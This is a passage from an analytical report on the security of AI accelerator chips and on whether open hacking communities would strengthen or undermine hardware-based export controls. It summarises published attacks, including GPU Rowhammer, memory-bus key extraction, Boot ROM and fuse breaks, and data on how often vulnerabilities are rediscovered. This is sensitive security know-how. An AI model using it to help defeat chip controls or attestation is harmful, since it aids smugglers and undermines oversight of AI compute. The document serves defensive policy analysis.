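A community needs to share tools, but the ban on sharing them probably doesn't explain the missing hobbyists, because console hackers faced the same ban and shared tools anyway. People went on hacking consoles after Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in January 2011, and after a US court sentenced a member of Team Xecuter, the group that sold devices for the Switch, to 40 months in prison in 2022. The mining card's owners also shared an unlocking tool, though they probably had less legal protection than a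 security researcher would.

Contracts may deter companies more than individuals. Nvidia's software licences forbid reverse engineering, but someone with a second-hand card can quietly ignore the ban. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery has much more to lose, so it might well refuse to let researchers attack its chips even where the law allows it.

### Four kinds of costly device that people did examine

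Researchers have publicly broken several kinds of equipment that few hobbyists could buy new.

Voting machines cost thousands of dollars, and their makers sell them to election offices. In July 2017 DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, opened a room called the Voting Village with more than 25 pieces of election equipment, most of which the organisers had bought on eBay and at government surplus sales. One visitor took control of a machine within about 90 minutes. The visitors had no personal use for an unlocked voting machine, but many of them cared about elections. They were able to act on that interest because used machines were available, an organiser supplied them, and the 2015 exemption explicitly covered voting machines. The event has been held again in later years, with newcomers each time. This is good evidence that an open community can form around an expensive device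 when someone else pays for the hardware.

Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant computers that banks and other companies use to store their most important secret keys. Some cost tens of thousands of dollars. At the Black Hat security conference in 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana described flaws in one manufacturer's module that let an attacker take it over and extract every secret in it. Both worked for Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, so they had an employer's budget and a professional reason to look for flaws. They told the manufacturer before the public. Specialists have broken other modules too, but the devices never gained a hobbyist following like that of game consoles.

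A large tractor can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and makers such as John Deere restrict the software owners need for some repairs. Farmers had a motive to get around these restrictions, because they lose money when they can't repair a machine at harvest time. In August 2022 an Australian researcher known as Sick Codes showed at DEF CON that he had taken full control of the computer in a John Deere display, and ran the game *Doom* on it. He worked on displays he had acquired separately, so he didn't have to buy or risk a tractor. US exemptions for repairing farm vehicles date from 2015, and by 2021 the rules also covered repairs to many consumer devices, according to GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021).

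Satellite terminals used to be specialist equipment. In 2014 Ruben Santamarta of the security company IOActive reported flaws in several professional models, which he had found mainly by studying their firmware, without having all the hardware. SpaceX later sold its Starlink terminals to households for about $500, well below what the early ones cost to build. In 2022 Lennert Wouters of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, used fault injection to get past a Starlink terminal's signature checks, with a custom circuit board that cost about $25. He reported the flaw to SpaceX, which pays for such reports.

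In each case somebody avoided paying full price, through surplus sales, a separate part, a subsidised product or an employer. A high price therefore affects who can do the research more than whether anyone does it. The sample is biased, though, because it would leave out any expensive device that nobody managed to examine.

The hardware security module is probably the best comparison for an H100. Both sit in guarded rooms, both can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the owners of both want the protections to hold. If the comparison is sound, salaried specialists will probably break the H100's protections occasionally, but a hobbyist community is unlikely to form.

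### A strong motive on cheap cards

Nvidia provided a test of motive in 2021, when it began limiting how fast some of its GeForce gaming cards could mine Ethereum so that miners would stop buying up cards meant for gamers. The limiter cut mining speed by nearly half whenever it detected Ethereum mining, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke*. The cheapest of these cards had a list price of $329, and unlocking them would nearly double a miner's daily output from each card.

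Miners and the companies that wrote their software immediately began trying to bypass the limit. Nvidia accidentally helped them by releasing a test driver without the limit for one card. After a year, their bypasses recovered only some of the lost speed. In February 2022, somebody advertised a complete unlocker, but it installed malware. Around the same time, intruders who had broken into Nvidia's systems threatened to publish a bypass, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA hackers threaten to leak data* reports that it was also for sale.

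NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, released the first full bypass in May 2022, about 15 months after the limiter appeared. Rival mining programs soon bypassed it too. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using miners, so the limiter no longer mattered.

Price was no obstacle here and the motive was very strong, yet businesses made most of the progress. Several of the leading mining programs were closed-source and took a small share of each user's earnings, so their developers had good reason to hide a working method from competitors and Nvidia. Owners could use the method without learning how it worked. Developers did defeat the limiter, but their work produced few of the notes and tools that help newcomers.

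A motive can therefore lead to secret or open work, depending partly on how people expect to benefit. The mining-card owners of 2026 mostly wanted to use their own cards, and lost little by explaining how. The mining-software companies were selling speed, so they had more to lose by sharing their methods.

### How far does the mining card separate price from motive?

The CMP 170HX alone isn't enough to separate the effect of price from that of motive, because Nvidia's locks caused both the card's low price and its owners' motive to hack it. Once Ethereum mining ended, the card was nearly worthless with the locks in place, so unlocking it was valuable.

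The timing doesn't settle the question either. The card's price fell from at least $400 in 2023 to $250 or less by the unlock in 2026, which supports the price explanation. But demand for memory to run language models at home had also grown, which supports the motive explanation.

Comparing it with other chips helps more:

| | Owner gains little from breaking a lock | Owner gains a lot |
|---|---|---|
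| Cheap | V100 modules: widely used at home, no known effort to break their security | CMP 170HX: open community and full unlock. CMP 100-210: one documented attempt, abandoned. GeForce mining limiter: broken, mostly by businesses |
| Expensive | H100: no hobbyist community | A800: no known public unlock |

The V100 is the most useful comparison because it became cheap without having a lock worth removing. Hobbyists bought it, soldered it and wrote about it, but didn't attack its security. All three cheap products that did have such a lock drew attempts to remove it. So a low price alone doesn't seem to prompt attacks, but a lock that owners want to remove seems to, at least on cheap hardware.

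The other half of the question is still open, because only the A800 combines a high price with a strong motive. Nvidia slowed the A800's links for the Chinese market, and companies that own thousands of the chips would gain from restoring the speed. They would also have good reason to keep quiet if they succeeded, so a high price may prevent an open hacking community from forming without stopping owners from breaking the chip's protections in private.

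If this reading is right, H100s that fall to $500 in the 2030s will mostly attract home builders, as the V100 has. Hackers would be more likely to take an interest if those chips had a restriction that their new owners wanted to remove.

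## Who tests these chips now, and what do they miss?

Few hobbyists work on data-center accelerators, so salaried specialists at Nvidia, universities, cloud companies and security firms do most of the public security testing. They have found serious flaws in the servers and software around the chips, and in the memory of cheaper Nvidia cards. Hardly any of their published work covers the boot code or fuses of an H100, although a government control would depend heavily on both.

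### Nvidia's own testers

Nvidia has an Offensive Security Research team that attacks products to find flaws before others do. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes one of the team's projects. A baseboard management controller is a small separate computer inside a server that administrators use to restart the machine or update its firmware remotely, even when the server is switched off. Nvidia's H100 servers have one.

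The team had a copy of a widely used controller's firmware but not the source code. It found 18 flaws and wrote exploits for nine. One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. From the controller, the team could take over the server and switch off its secure boot. American Megatrends, the company that supplied the firmware, fixed the flaws after Nvidia reported them.

This matters for location checks because Nvidia's monitoring software estimates a chip's location partly from server data. Someone who controls the server might be able to falsify that data, though they couldn't forge the GPU's signature.

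The team can presumably also see Nvidia's source code, chip designs and test hardware, so it is probably better placed than any outsider to find flaws in an H100. But this detailed account is about another company's product. Nvidia regularly credits its own staff with finding flaws in its products, and outsiders can't tell from a credit how hard the staff looked or what they left untested. A government that relied on this work would largely have to trust Nvidia.

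### Cloud companies, security firms and AI systems

Cloud companies rent the same hardware to customers who don't trust one another, so they have good reason to test it. In 2023 Google published a review of Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. Intel helped with the review, which confirmed ten security problems. In early 2025 Google researchers described a weakness in how AMD's processors check signatures on their lowest-level code. The weakness let the researchers load code that AMD had never signed, much as the Switch hackers had done with Nvidia's Falcon. Both projects examined ordinary server processors (CPUs), not accelerators.

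Security firms have found flaws closer to the GPU. In July 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated software packages called containers use a GPU. The flaw let a malicious container take control of the whole server. In January 2024 Trail of Bits showed that GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination could leave data, including parts of a chatbot's answers, where another program could read it. Nvidia's GPUs did not have this flaw.

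Wiz and Trail of Bits both looked for ways one user could harm another, which is what cloud customers worry about. A government control, however, has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Few private customers have any reason to pay for testing against such attacks, so commercial testing will tend to miss flaws that an owner could exploit, even when the testers are excellent.

AI systems search for flaws too. In August 2025 Google fixed a critical flaw in ANGLE, the graphics layer of its Chrome browser, and credited its AI system Big Sleep with finding it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Nvidia and other large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, so they could check their own software. It isn't clear how many flaws in GPU drivers or firmware Nvidia has found this way.

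AI should help most where it can read the code. Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its driver and distributes much of its GPU firmware in driver packages. An AI system can't read a Boot ROM that the chip doesn't expose, and it needs someone with a board to run physical tests.

### What outsiders could learn about the H100

The most detailed public study of the H100's security covers confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. A government control faces a similar problem, because in both cases the suspected attacker is the person with physical access.

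Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University had a server with eight H100s but tested one at a time, because their system did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. They first published the work as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). They presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues), at the MLSys conference in 2026.

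They modified the open-source part of Nvidia's driver to record what it sent to the chip, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts. This let them measure several things directly:

- **Control registers.** These are small storage locations through which the server controls the GPU. The researchers tried to read about 4.2 million of them. With the protection off, 7.94% returned a value other than zero. With it on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. The researchers couldn't tell what all of these were for, and asked Nvidia to explain them.
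- **Commands.** They decoded 1,588 types of command between the driver and the GPU's management processor. The contents were encrypted, but most of the accompanying labels were not. A hostile operator could follow some of the GPU's activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands.
- **Timing.** Large memory transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, which could reveal roughly how much data was moving.

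The security processors inside the GPU remained closed to the researchers. According to Nvidia's patents, one processor produces the attestation report, but according to a talk by Nvidia engineers, another does. The researchers couldn't determine which was right. They also couldn't observe the processors' full startup order, so they took it from an Nvidia engineer's forum post. Of the six routes by which data reaches the GPU, they could not assess the one used by CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because the software is closed-source. In the 2025 version, Gu and colleagues called some of their explanations "well-reasoned speculations".

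The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia. They did not try to break the Boot ROM or extract a key, so the study offers little evidence that those parts are secure. It does show how much depends on them. Gu and colleagues write that each GPU's secret identity key is stored in fuses, and that the chip uses it to certify the key that signs attestation reports. Kate's attack on the mining card gave her control of the fuses on the older GA100 die, though she did not report reading any secret key. No public test of the same kind is known for the H100.

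According to Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), researchers have also rarely examined the security of GPUs shared between virtual machines, even though such sharing is widespread. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, they found a way for information to leak between these virtual machines.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Nvidia's confidential computing needs a CPU from Intel or AMD that can create a protected virtual machine, whose contents are hidden from the server's operator. The customer's data sits in this virtual machine before it goes to the GPU, and a program there checks the GPU's attestation. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore undermine the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU itself.

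In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these CPU protections. Each used a small device on the memory bus, the connection between a CPU and its memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and British universities, used a device that cost about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost less than $1,000. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Later, in October, a team that again included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue announced TEE.fail, which worked on the current type, DDR5, and cost about as much as WireTap.

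The weakness was that the CPUs' memory encryption always produces the same result for the same data stored in the same place, so someone who watches or alters the memory traffic can learn things that encryption should hide. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted secret keys that CPUs use for attestation, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine look protected. TEE.fail showed that this could also defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, because the customer would be trusting a GPU check run by a fake virtual machine.

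Intel and AMD replied that these protections were never meant to withstand this kind of physical attack. That may be a fair answer to a cloud customer who trusts the data center's guards, but it is less helpful to a government that suspects the data center's owner.

None of these researchers extracted a key from a GPU, so an attacker with only a stolen CPU key couldn't forge the GPU signature that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence checks. A stolen CPU key is a greater threat to proposed systems for reporting how somebody used a chip, if the reports depend on software running in a protected virtual machine.

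The same devices would not work on the H100's own memory, which sits inside the chip's package. An attacker would have to open the package to reach the memory's connections, which Gu and colleagues say would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia excludes such attacks from the threats its confidential computing is meant to stop.

### Five attacks on graphics memory

Software can also attack memory from inside the machine. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. When a program reads one row rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014, but nobody had shown it on a separate graphics card until 2025.

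In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto flipped eight bits in the memory of an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card. They showed that a single flip could cut the accuracy of another user's image-recognition model from 80% to 0.1%. Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow AI work by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off.

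Three stronger attacks followed in April 2026:

- Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, tested 25 cards from two Nvidia generations and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. They used the flips to read and change all of the host computer's memory.
- A separate team did much the same with GeForge. Its lead author, Wan, in *GeForge*, notes that it also worked on a second model, the RTX 3060. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) gives 1,171 flips on that gaming card and 202 on the workstation card.
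- Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, took control of the host even when it used an IOMMU, a safeguard that limits which parts of the computer's memory a GPU can reach. The other two attacks needed that safeguard to be off.

Error correction still stopped all of these. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) presented an attack that flipped so many bits that some of the flips fell close together, where error correction could not repair them. With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. The researchers also took control of the host computer.

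| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on the A6000 | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruin another user's AI model |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | Control the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | Nearly all A6000s tested | 758 | Control the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control the host with error correction on (shown on the A6000) |

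The flip rates are from the comparison in GPUThor, measured with error correction off. They are approximate, and Hu and colleagues give a higher figure for their own attack, about 2,000 per GB. GPUThor's headline figure of 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks compares results from its best card, an A5000, with the earlier attacks' results on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase was about 150 to 7,200 times.

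The Next Web reported that, even with error correction on, GPUThor could take over the host through any of the four cards. The researchers showed this only on their own A6000. They had rented the other three models from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn error correction on.

These attacks are a serious problem for people who share a card or run untrusted programs on one, but they are less useful to an owner who wants to defeat a restriction. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who gains powers over the GPU equivalent to those of its driver, and an owner already controls the driver. Bit flips in the GPU's protected firmware could be more useful to an owner, but none of the researchers reported any.

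### Did affordability choose the A6000?

Researchers tested all five attacks on the A6000, although no leading company trains its largest models on it. It uses GDDR6 memory rather than the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in an A100 or H100. Price was one reason for the choice. Lin and colleagues explain that GPU memory is soldered to the card, so they couldn't swap in new memory chips as Rowhammer researchers do with ordinary computers. Each new sample required another card, which could cost thousands of dollars.

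But the Toronto team also tested a server chip, a rented A100, in its first study and got no bit flips. The team's search of the A6000 took roughly 30 hours, according to Hu and colleagues. Renting an H100 for that long would cost about $82 at October 2026 rates, so a university could easily afford a first test of a server card.

Early success influenced which hardware researchers tested next. Lin and colleagues write that they used the A6000 for GPUBreach because code for attacking it was already public. They set aside the sharing features found mainly on server cards because nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on HBM. Both choices were sensible for a team that needed working bit flips to build on, but they meant that most of the effort went into a card already known to be vulnerable.

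Owning the cards mattered more as the attacks became more destructive. The GPUThor team used only its own cards for tests with error correction enabled, because those tests crash the GPU repeatedly and can make it report itself as defective. Cloud providers are unlikely to welcome that. Buying an H100 for such tests would cost about $30,000, while Google paid a $600 reward for the GPUBreach report.

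So affordability seems to better explain how many cards the teams tested, and how roughly they could treat them, than why they chose the A6000, which was affordable but was also the first card that worked.

University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) lists the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, among the funders of GPUBreach. The researchers published their work and code, although an agency of this kind may have reasons to keep flaws secret.

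### What do we know about server memory?

The public tests of HBM in running GPUs are few and small. The first study found no bit flips on one A100. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues also rented an A30, a cheaper server card with the same GA100 die as the A100, and found no flips in the 1 GB they tested of its 24 GB.

Neither result rules out a flaw. *GPUHammer* suggests that the A100's memory might be harder to disturb, or might have a different built-in defence that the attack didn't get past. The A100's memory chips may also correct single flips internally, before any program can see them. The H100's memory does correct flips this way, so a test could find none on an H100 even if the attack had caused some.

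HBM cells can suffer disturbance errors. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) tested four HBM2 chips in the lab for a related effect, which spreads along columns of cells instead of rows, and found all four vulnerable. The chips had 1.6 to 2.4 times as many errors as when they were left idle. But for one to four seconds at a time, the researchers had switched off the regular refresh that restores each cell's charge. A working GPU refreshes its memory far more often, so the tests did not demonstrate an attack on an accelerator.

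The Next Web relayed a report that GPUThor's takeover of the host could still work on A100 servers. The paper argues only that the A100 has a similar kind of error correction, which would also fail if three bits flipped close together. Nobody has publicly demonstrated even one bit flip on an A100 using this method.

Nvidia's Rowhammer notice suggests that several generations of its chips may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, according to Lin and colleagues. Yet OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among US researchers, told its members that Nvidia recommends data-center products to customers who need more assurance. That advice is reasonable on present evidence, but the evidence is limited. Even if half of all A100s were vulnerable, a test of one card would have a 50% chance of missing the problem.

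### What a count of fixes reveals

In autumn 2026 Nvidia published a security bulletin with 114 fixes for older cards. Nvidia was therefore still maintaining those cards, and somebody was finding flaws in them. Without more detail, the number of fixes is very weak evidence of how secure the cards are.

The number of fixes in the bulletin depends on both how many flaws the product has and what share of them testers find. A total of 114 could mean that testers found 95% of 120 flaws, leaving six, but it could equally mean that they found 10% of 1,140, leaving more than a thousand. Likewise, a sudden rise in fixes may mean that the code got worse or that more people or AI systems were checking it.

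A count also gives every flaw the same weight. For a government control, one permanent flaw like the one in Falcon could matter more than a hundred driver bugs that Nvidia can fix with an update.

Vendors and security staff usually track flaws by CVE number, which identifies an entry in a shared public catalogue, but some flaws never get one. OSG notes that GPUThor has no CVE number, and that a driver update can't fully fix it because the weakness is in the memory hardware. Someone who judged Nvidia's cards by numbered fixes would miss the strongest memory attack published against them.

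A low count of published flaws is no more reassuring than any other clean record, and Nvidia might have found flaws it did not publish. A bulletin would be much more informative if it also listed who had tested each part, for how long, and with what access.

### Who can examine each layer?

Universities and security firms have better equipment than most hobbyists, but they have only the access to a chip that a renter or owner has. They have the least access to the parts that a control relies on most. Outsiders have studied the drivers extensively, but the clearest public breaks of Nvidia's boot code and fuses came from people working on a games console and a mining card.

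| Layer | Somebody renting a chip | An owner with the board | Nvidia | Public work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes, and part of the source code is open | Yes | Yes | Extensive, including the H100 confidential-computing study |
| Firmware | Partly, from files that come with the driver | Partly, and can also study the board | Yes | Signed code broken on the GA100 die; mostly inferred on the H100 |
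| Boot code | Only from the outside, by watching what it does | Mostly the same, plus physical attacks | Yes | Broken on Falcon; no known public break on Hopper |
| Fuses | Almost nothing | Yes, at the risk of ruining the chip | Yes | Broken on the GA100 die; no known public test on Hopper |
| Package, including the memory inside | Memory only, through software | Yes, with specialist equipment and probably at the cost of the chip | Yes | No flips in small tests of an A100 and an A30 |

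## Does the absence protect controlled chips or leave their flaws unfound?

The lack of a hobbyist community around current accelerators could either help or hurt government controls. Hobbyists who studied an H100 in the open would probably find flaws, and Nvidia could then fix some of them. But the hobbyists would also publish tools that smugglers could download.

### What public scrutiny supplies

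People who study a lock in public do at least five things for those who rely on it:

1. They find flaws, including kinds that few customers would pay anyone to look for.
2. They check claims. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, describe a flaw that the public CVE catalogue listed as able only to crash a system. Researchers who held the flaw privately knew that it could also give an attacker extra privileges.
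3. They show how long a lock lasts under attack. The few hundred hours of work that broke the Switch's security processor tell someone planning a control more than years in which nobody published anything.
4. They train newcomers. A government that wants to test its own controls needs people with this experience.
5. They give rival governments grounds to trust the same mechanism.

Nvidia's testers can privately do much of the work of finding flaws and checking the chips. But secret tests do little to reassure a rival government, because it would have to trust the testers to believe the results.

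### Why rivals would want an open design

The fullest argument for openness comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), who propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in *Interim Report*. Each accelerator would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles security. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could enforce rules such as a limit on the size of a training run. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator.

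Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that every party to an agreement can audit it, and strong enough to resist tampering by a state. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that a secret American design has no hidden off switch. But if the design is public, American officials have to believe that a Chinese operator who has read all of it still can't defeat it.

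*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues against simply trusting the security features in today's commercial chips. Chipmakers design those features for lower stakes and cut back on security testing to beat competitors to market, and buyers usually can't judge how secure the chips are. Aarne and Petrie think an unhurried, open process with expert review could produce much more secure chips, and they suggest open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible starting points.

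Aarne and Petrie also concede that reviewers can miss a deliberately planted weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening two encryption standards in this way. Physical defences are even harder to check, because the science behind them is less mature than cryptography. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another. If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed.

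This is a good argument for letting people look for flaws, but permission doesn't ensure that anyone will. Ablon and Bogart found that privately held flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.5 years in open-source software and 6.9 years in closed-source software, which is no real difference in a sample that small. An open chip design would probably need paid reviewers, or a reason for volunteers to care. Affordable hardware would also help volunteers. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration unit built from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, although they did not intend it to meet their full security requirements.

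### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A hostile laboratory may already know of flaws in these chips, so it matters how often public researchers rediscover them. If researchers tend to find the same flaws, their work exposes what the laboratory has kept secret. If they find different ones, the flaws the laboratory knows about stay secret and smugglers also get new attacks.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery in software. Ablon and Bogart, of the American research organisation RAND, used the private records of a group they call BUSBY, which looks for zero-day flaws (flaws the maker has not yet fixed) and writes exploits for them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each year, the researchers calculated the share of the group's stock that became public, then removed those exploits before calculating the next year's share.

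The share was 5.76% in the median year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Over 90 days, the median was 0.87%. Over the full 14 years, the total was about 40%, though this includes eight exploits that BUSBY itself made public.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used bug reports instead, looking for serious flaws that at least two independent parties had reported in the same program. Its first version, in July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at roughly 15 to 20% a year. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was this high, US agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or face tougher scrutiny over the ones they kept.

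The first estimate was too high. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), published later that month, Herr and Schneier admitted two mistakes. First, many of the duplicate reports for Google's Chrome browser were repeat filings of the same flaw by Google's automated testing system or by one person. Second, Herr and colleagues had suggested that rediscovery of flaws known to the US government might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this because there is no public account of the NSA's stock of flaws.

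They then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and published a revised version in October:

| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

So the number to compare with RAND's 5.76% is 12.7%, though there is some dispute about what should count. Herr and colleagues still include cases in which Google's automated system and an outsider found the same flaw. That seems fair, since an attacker can run similar software, but it isn't quite what most people think of as two researchers making the same discovery.

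Both studies could miss many second discoveries. Bug reports show a second discovery only if it comes before the maker publishes a fix, because afterwards nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. People who intend to use a flaw don't report it. Even famous cases can be missing. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

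RAND's data, on the other hand, came from a single source in a secretive trade, and outsiders can't check them. They also measure how often flaws found by a private group become public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy are most concerned with a slightly different question, which is how often rival agencies find the same flaws. Two agencies might share more flaws than an agency and the public do, because they use similar methods, or fewer, because each stops looking once it has a few good flaws in a product. Ablon and Bogart mention both possibilities but had no data to choose between them.

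A leak by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers provides a little direct evidence. The group published hacking tools that used five serious flaws known to the NSA. According to Herr and colleagues, somebody else had already used one of the five, and the affected product's maker had fixed it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but nobody knows how typical those five flaws were.

### What the rates imply over five years

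A control on a chip has to last for years. If somebody else finds a flaw with probability *r* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that they find it within five years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^5.

| Yearly rate | Source | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 25% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 49% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end of first version | 56% |
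| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android only | 71% |

The first row is probably too low, even for the flaws that Ablon and Bogart studied. They also followed 127 of the exploits individually, and by that method half had become public after 5.07 years and the average life was 6.9 years. That average corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 13.5%, close to the revised figure from Herr and colleagues. The two studies nearly agree over five years, although people usually cite them as opposites.

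RAND's two results presumably differ in part because they cover different sets of exploits. The yearly figure includes exploits that stopped working because the maker had rewritten the code for other reasons, and some whose status was uncertain. The individual follow-up leaves those out, which makes public discovery look somewhat more common.

Compounding the 12.7% is also doubtful. More than 60% of the second reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 took longer than six months. This suggests that a flaw becomes less likely to be found again after the first few months. But the records mostly stop when the fix comes out, so they can't show what would have happened to a flaw that stayed open for five years.

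People in the trade also disagree. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. For heavily studied software, about half in five years is a reasonable working figure, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### Why chips may differ

A flaw can be rediscovered only if at least two people are looking for flaws. Herr and colleagues found almost no rediscovery in Chrome in 2009, soon after its launch, and thought this might be because few people were studying it yet. A low rediscovery rate in the H100's boot code could have the same cause, so it would be weak evidence of how hard the flaws are to find.

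Other differences could raise the rediscovery rate. A Boot ROM is tiny compared with a web browser, so two people who search it thoroughly are more likely to find the same mistake. Independent researchers found the same flaws in the Switch's start-up code, in its Falcon security processor and in the GA100 die. These cases overstate the rate, though, since some of the finders published partly because someone else had found the same flaw.

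Both studies also predate AI systems that search for flaws. Herr and colleagues note that people often rediscover a flaw because they use similar tools. If a Chinese laboratory and an American university use similar AI models to analyze the same Nvidia firmware, they may well get similar results. Sharing similar AI tools should matter less for physical attacks, which still require someone with access to a board.

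The largest difference is that a chip maker can't change Boot ROM code after someone discovers a flaw. Software makers change their code constantly, and exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because of these changes, without anyone else noticing the flaw. Ablon and Bogart call flaws "immortal" if they are in products that the maker no longer updates, and they counted 13 among the 207. A serious Boot ROM flaw is immortal from the day the chip leaves the factory, even if the maker wants to fix it.

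After someone publishes a software flaw, users can install the fix before attackers reach them, although many don't. Ablon and Bogart cite the Conficker worm, which still infected nearly a million machines six years after a fix came out. A flaw in silicon can't be fixed on chips already sold, which benefits smugglers who hold them.

### Would public tools arm smugglers?

One view is that the absence of hobbyist hackers protects the controls. A typical smuggler can set up a shell company and fool an inspector but doesn't know how to attack a Boot ROM. A fairly modest lock would stop such smugglers as long as nobody had published a way around it, whereas a public tool would help all of them at once. The mining card case also showed that hobbyists with AI coding tools can repeat a difficult attack once someone has described it.

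No prominent author seems to have made this case about accelerators in particular. The closest argument is about software in general. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that finding and fixing flaws did much good in the long run.

But traders who can't develop an attack themselves can buy one. Suppose a private attack costs $1 million to develop and then works on every chip of the same model. Spread over 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian case that CNAS described, that is about $417 per chip, a small addition to a price of $30,000. The $1 million figure is a guess, but even a $10 million attack would cost less than a sixth of the price of the chips. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. The Chinese repair shops already have the equipment and the customers.

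A lack of published attacks would therefore mostly hinder small smugglers, and only until someone started selling an attack. That might still help in the first year or two of a new control.

A better design could also reduce the harm from publishing an attack. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, argues that defeating these controls should cost at least as much for the thousandth chip as for the first. If each chip had its own secret that attackers could extract only with custom hardware, smugglers would still have a lot of work to do after a method was published. A coding mistake shared by all the chips, however, would make the attack cheap for everyone.

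### Does an untested lock look stronger than it is?

The opposite view is that the absence of hobbyist hackers misleads people. Aarne and Petrie complain that commercial chip makers rush their testing and that buyers can't assess the result. Their complaints support this view, since a clean record may reassure both groups.

Trusting a hardware control that fails could leave a government worse off than having no control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if regulators were confident enough in hardware controls, they might not need to extend export bans to more countries. Chips could then go to buyers whom a ban would have excluded. O'Gara and colleagues also say that confidence might have to be extremely high before anyone rolled back existing export controls, and they list protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an unsolved problem.

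However, an official who knows how few people have tested a chip will give its clean record almost no weight. The lack of hobbyist hackers does harm when somebody mistakes that record for evidence that the chip is secure. It also creates a problem for careful officials, because it leaves them with very little else to judge the chip by.

### Do state laboratories make hobbyists irrelevant?

Rohlf compares chip controls to digital rights management (DRM), which restricts how customers copy films, music and games. Both are meant to stop the person who holds the device. Rohlf expects attackers to spend far more on defeating export controls than anyone spends on jailbreaking an iPhone. He advises planners to assume that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw.

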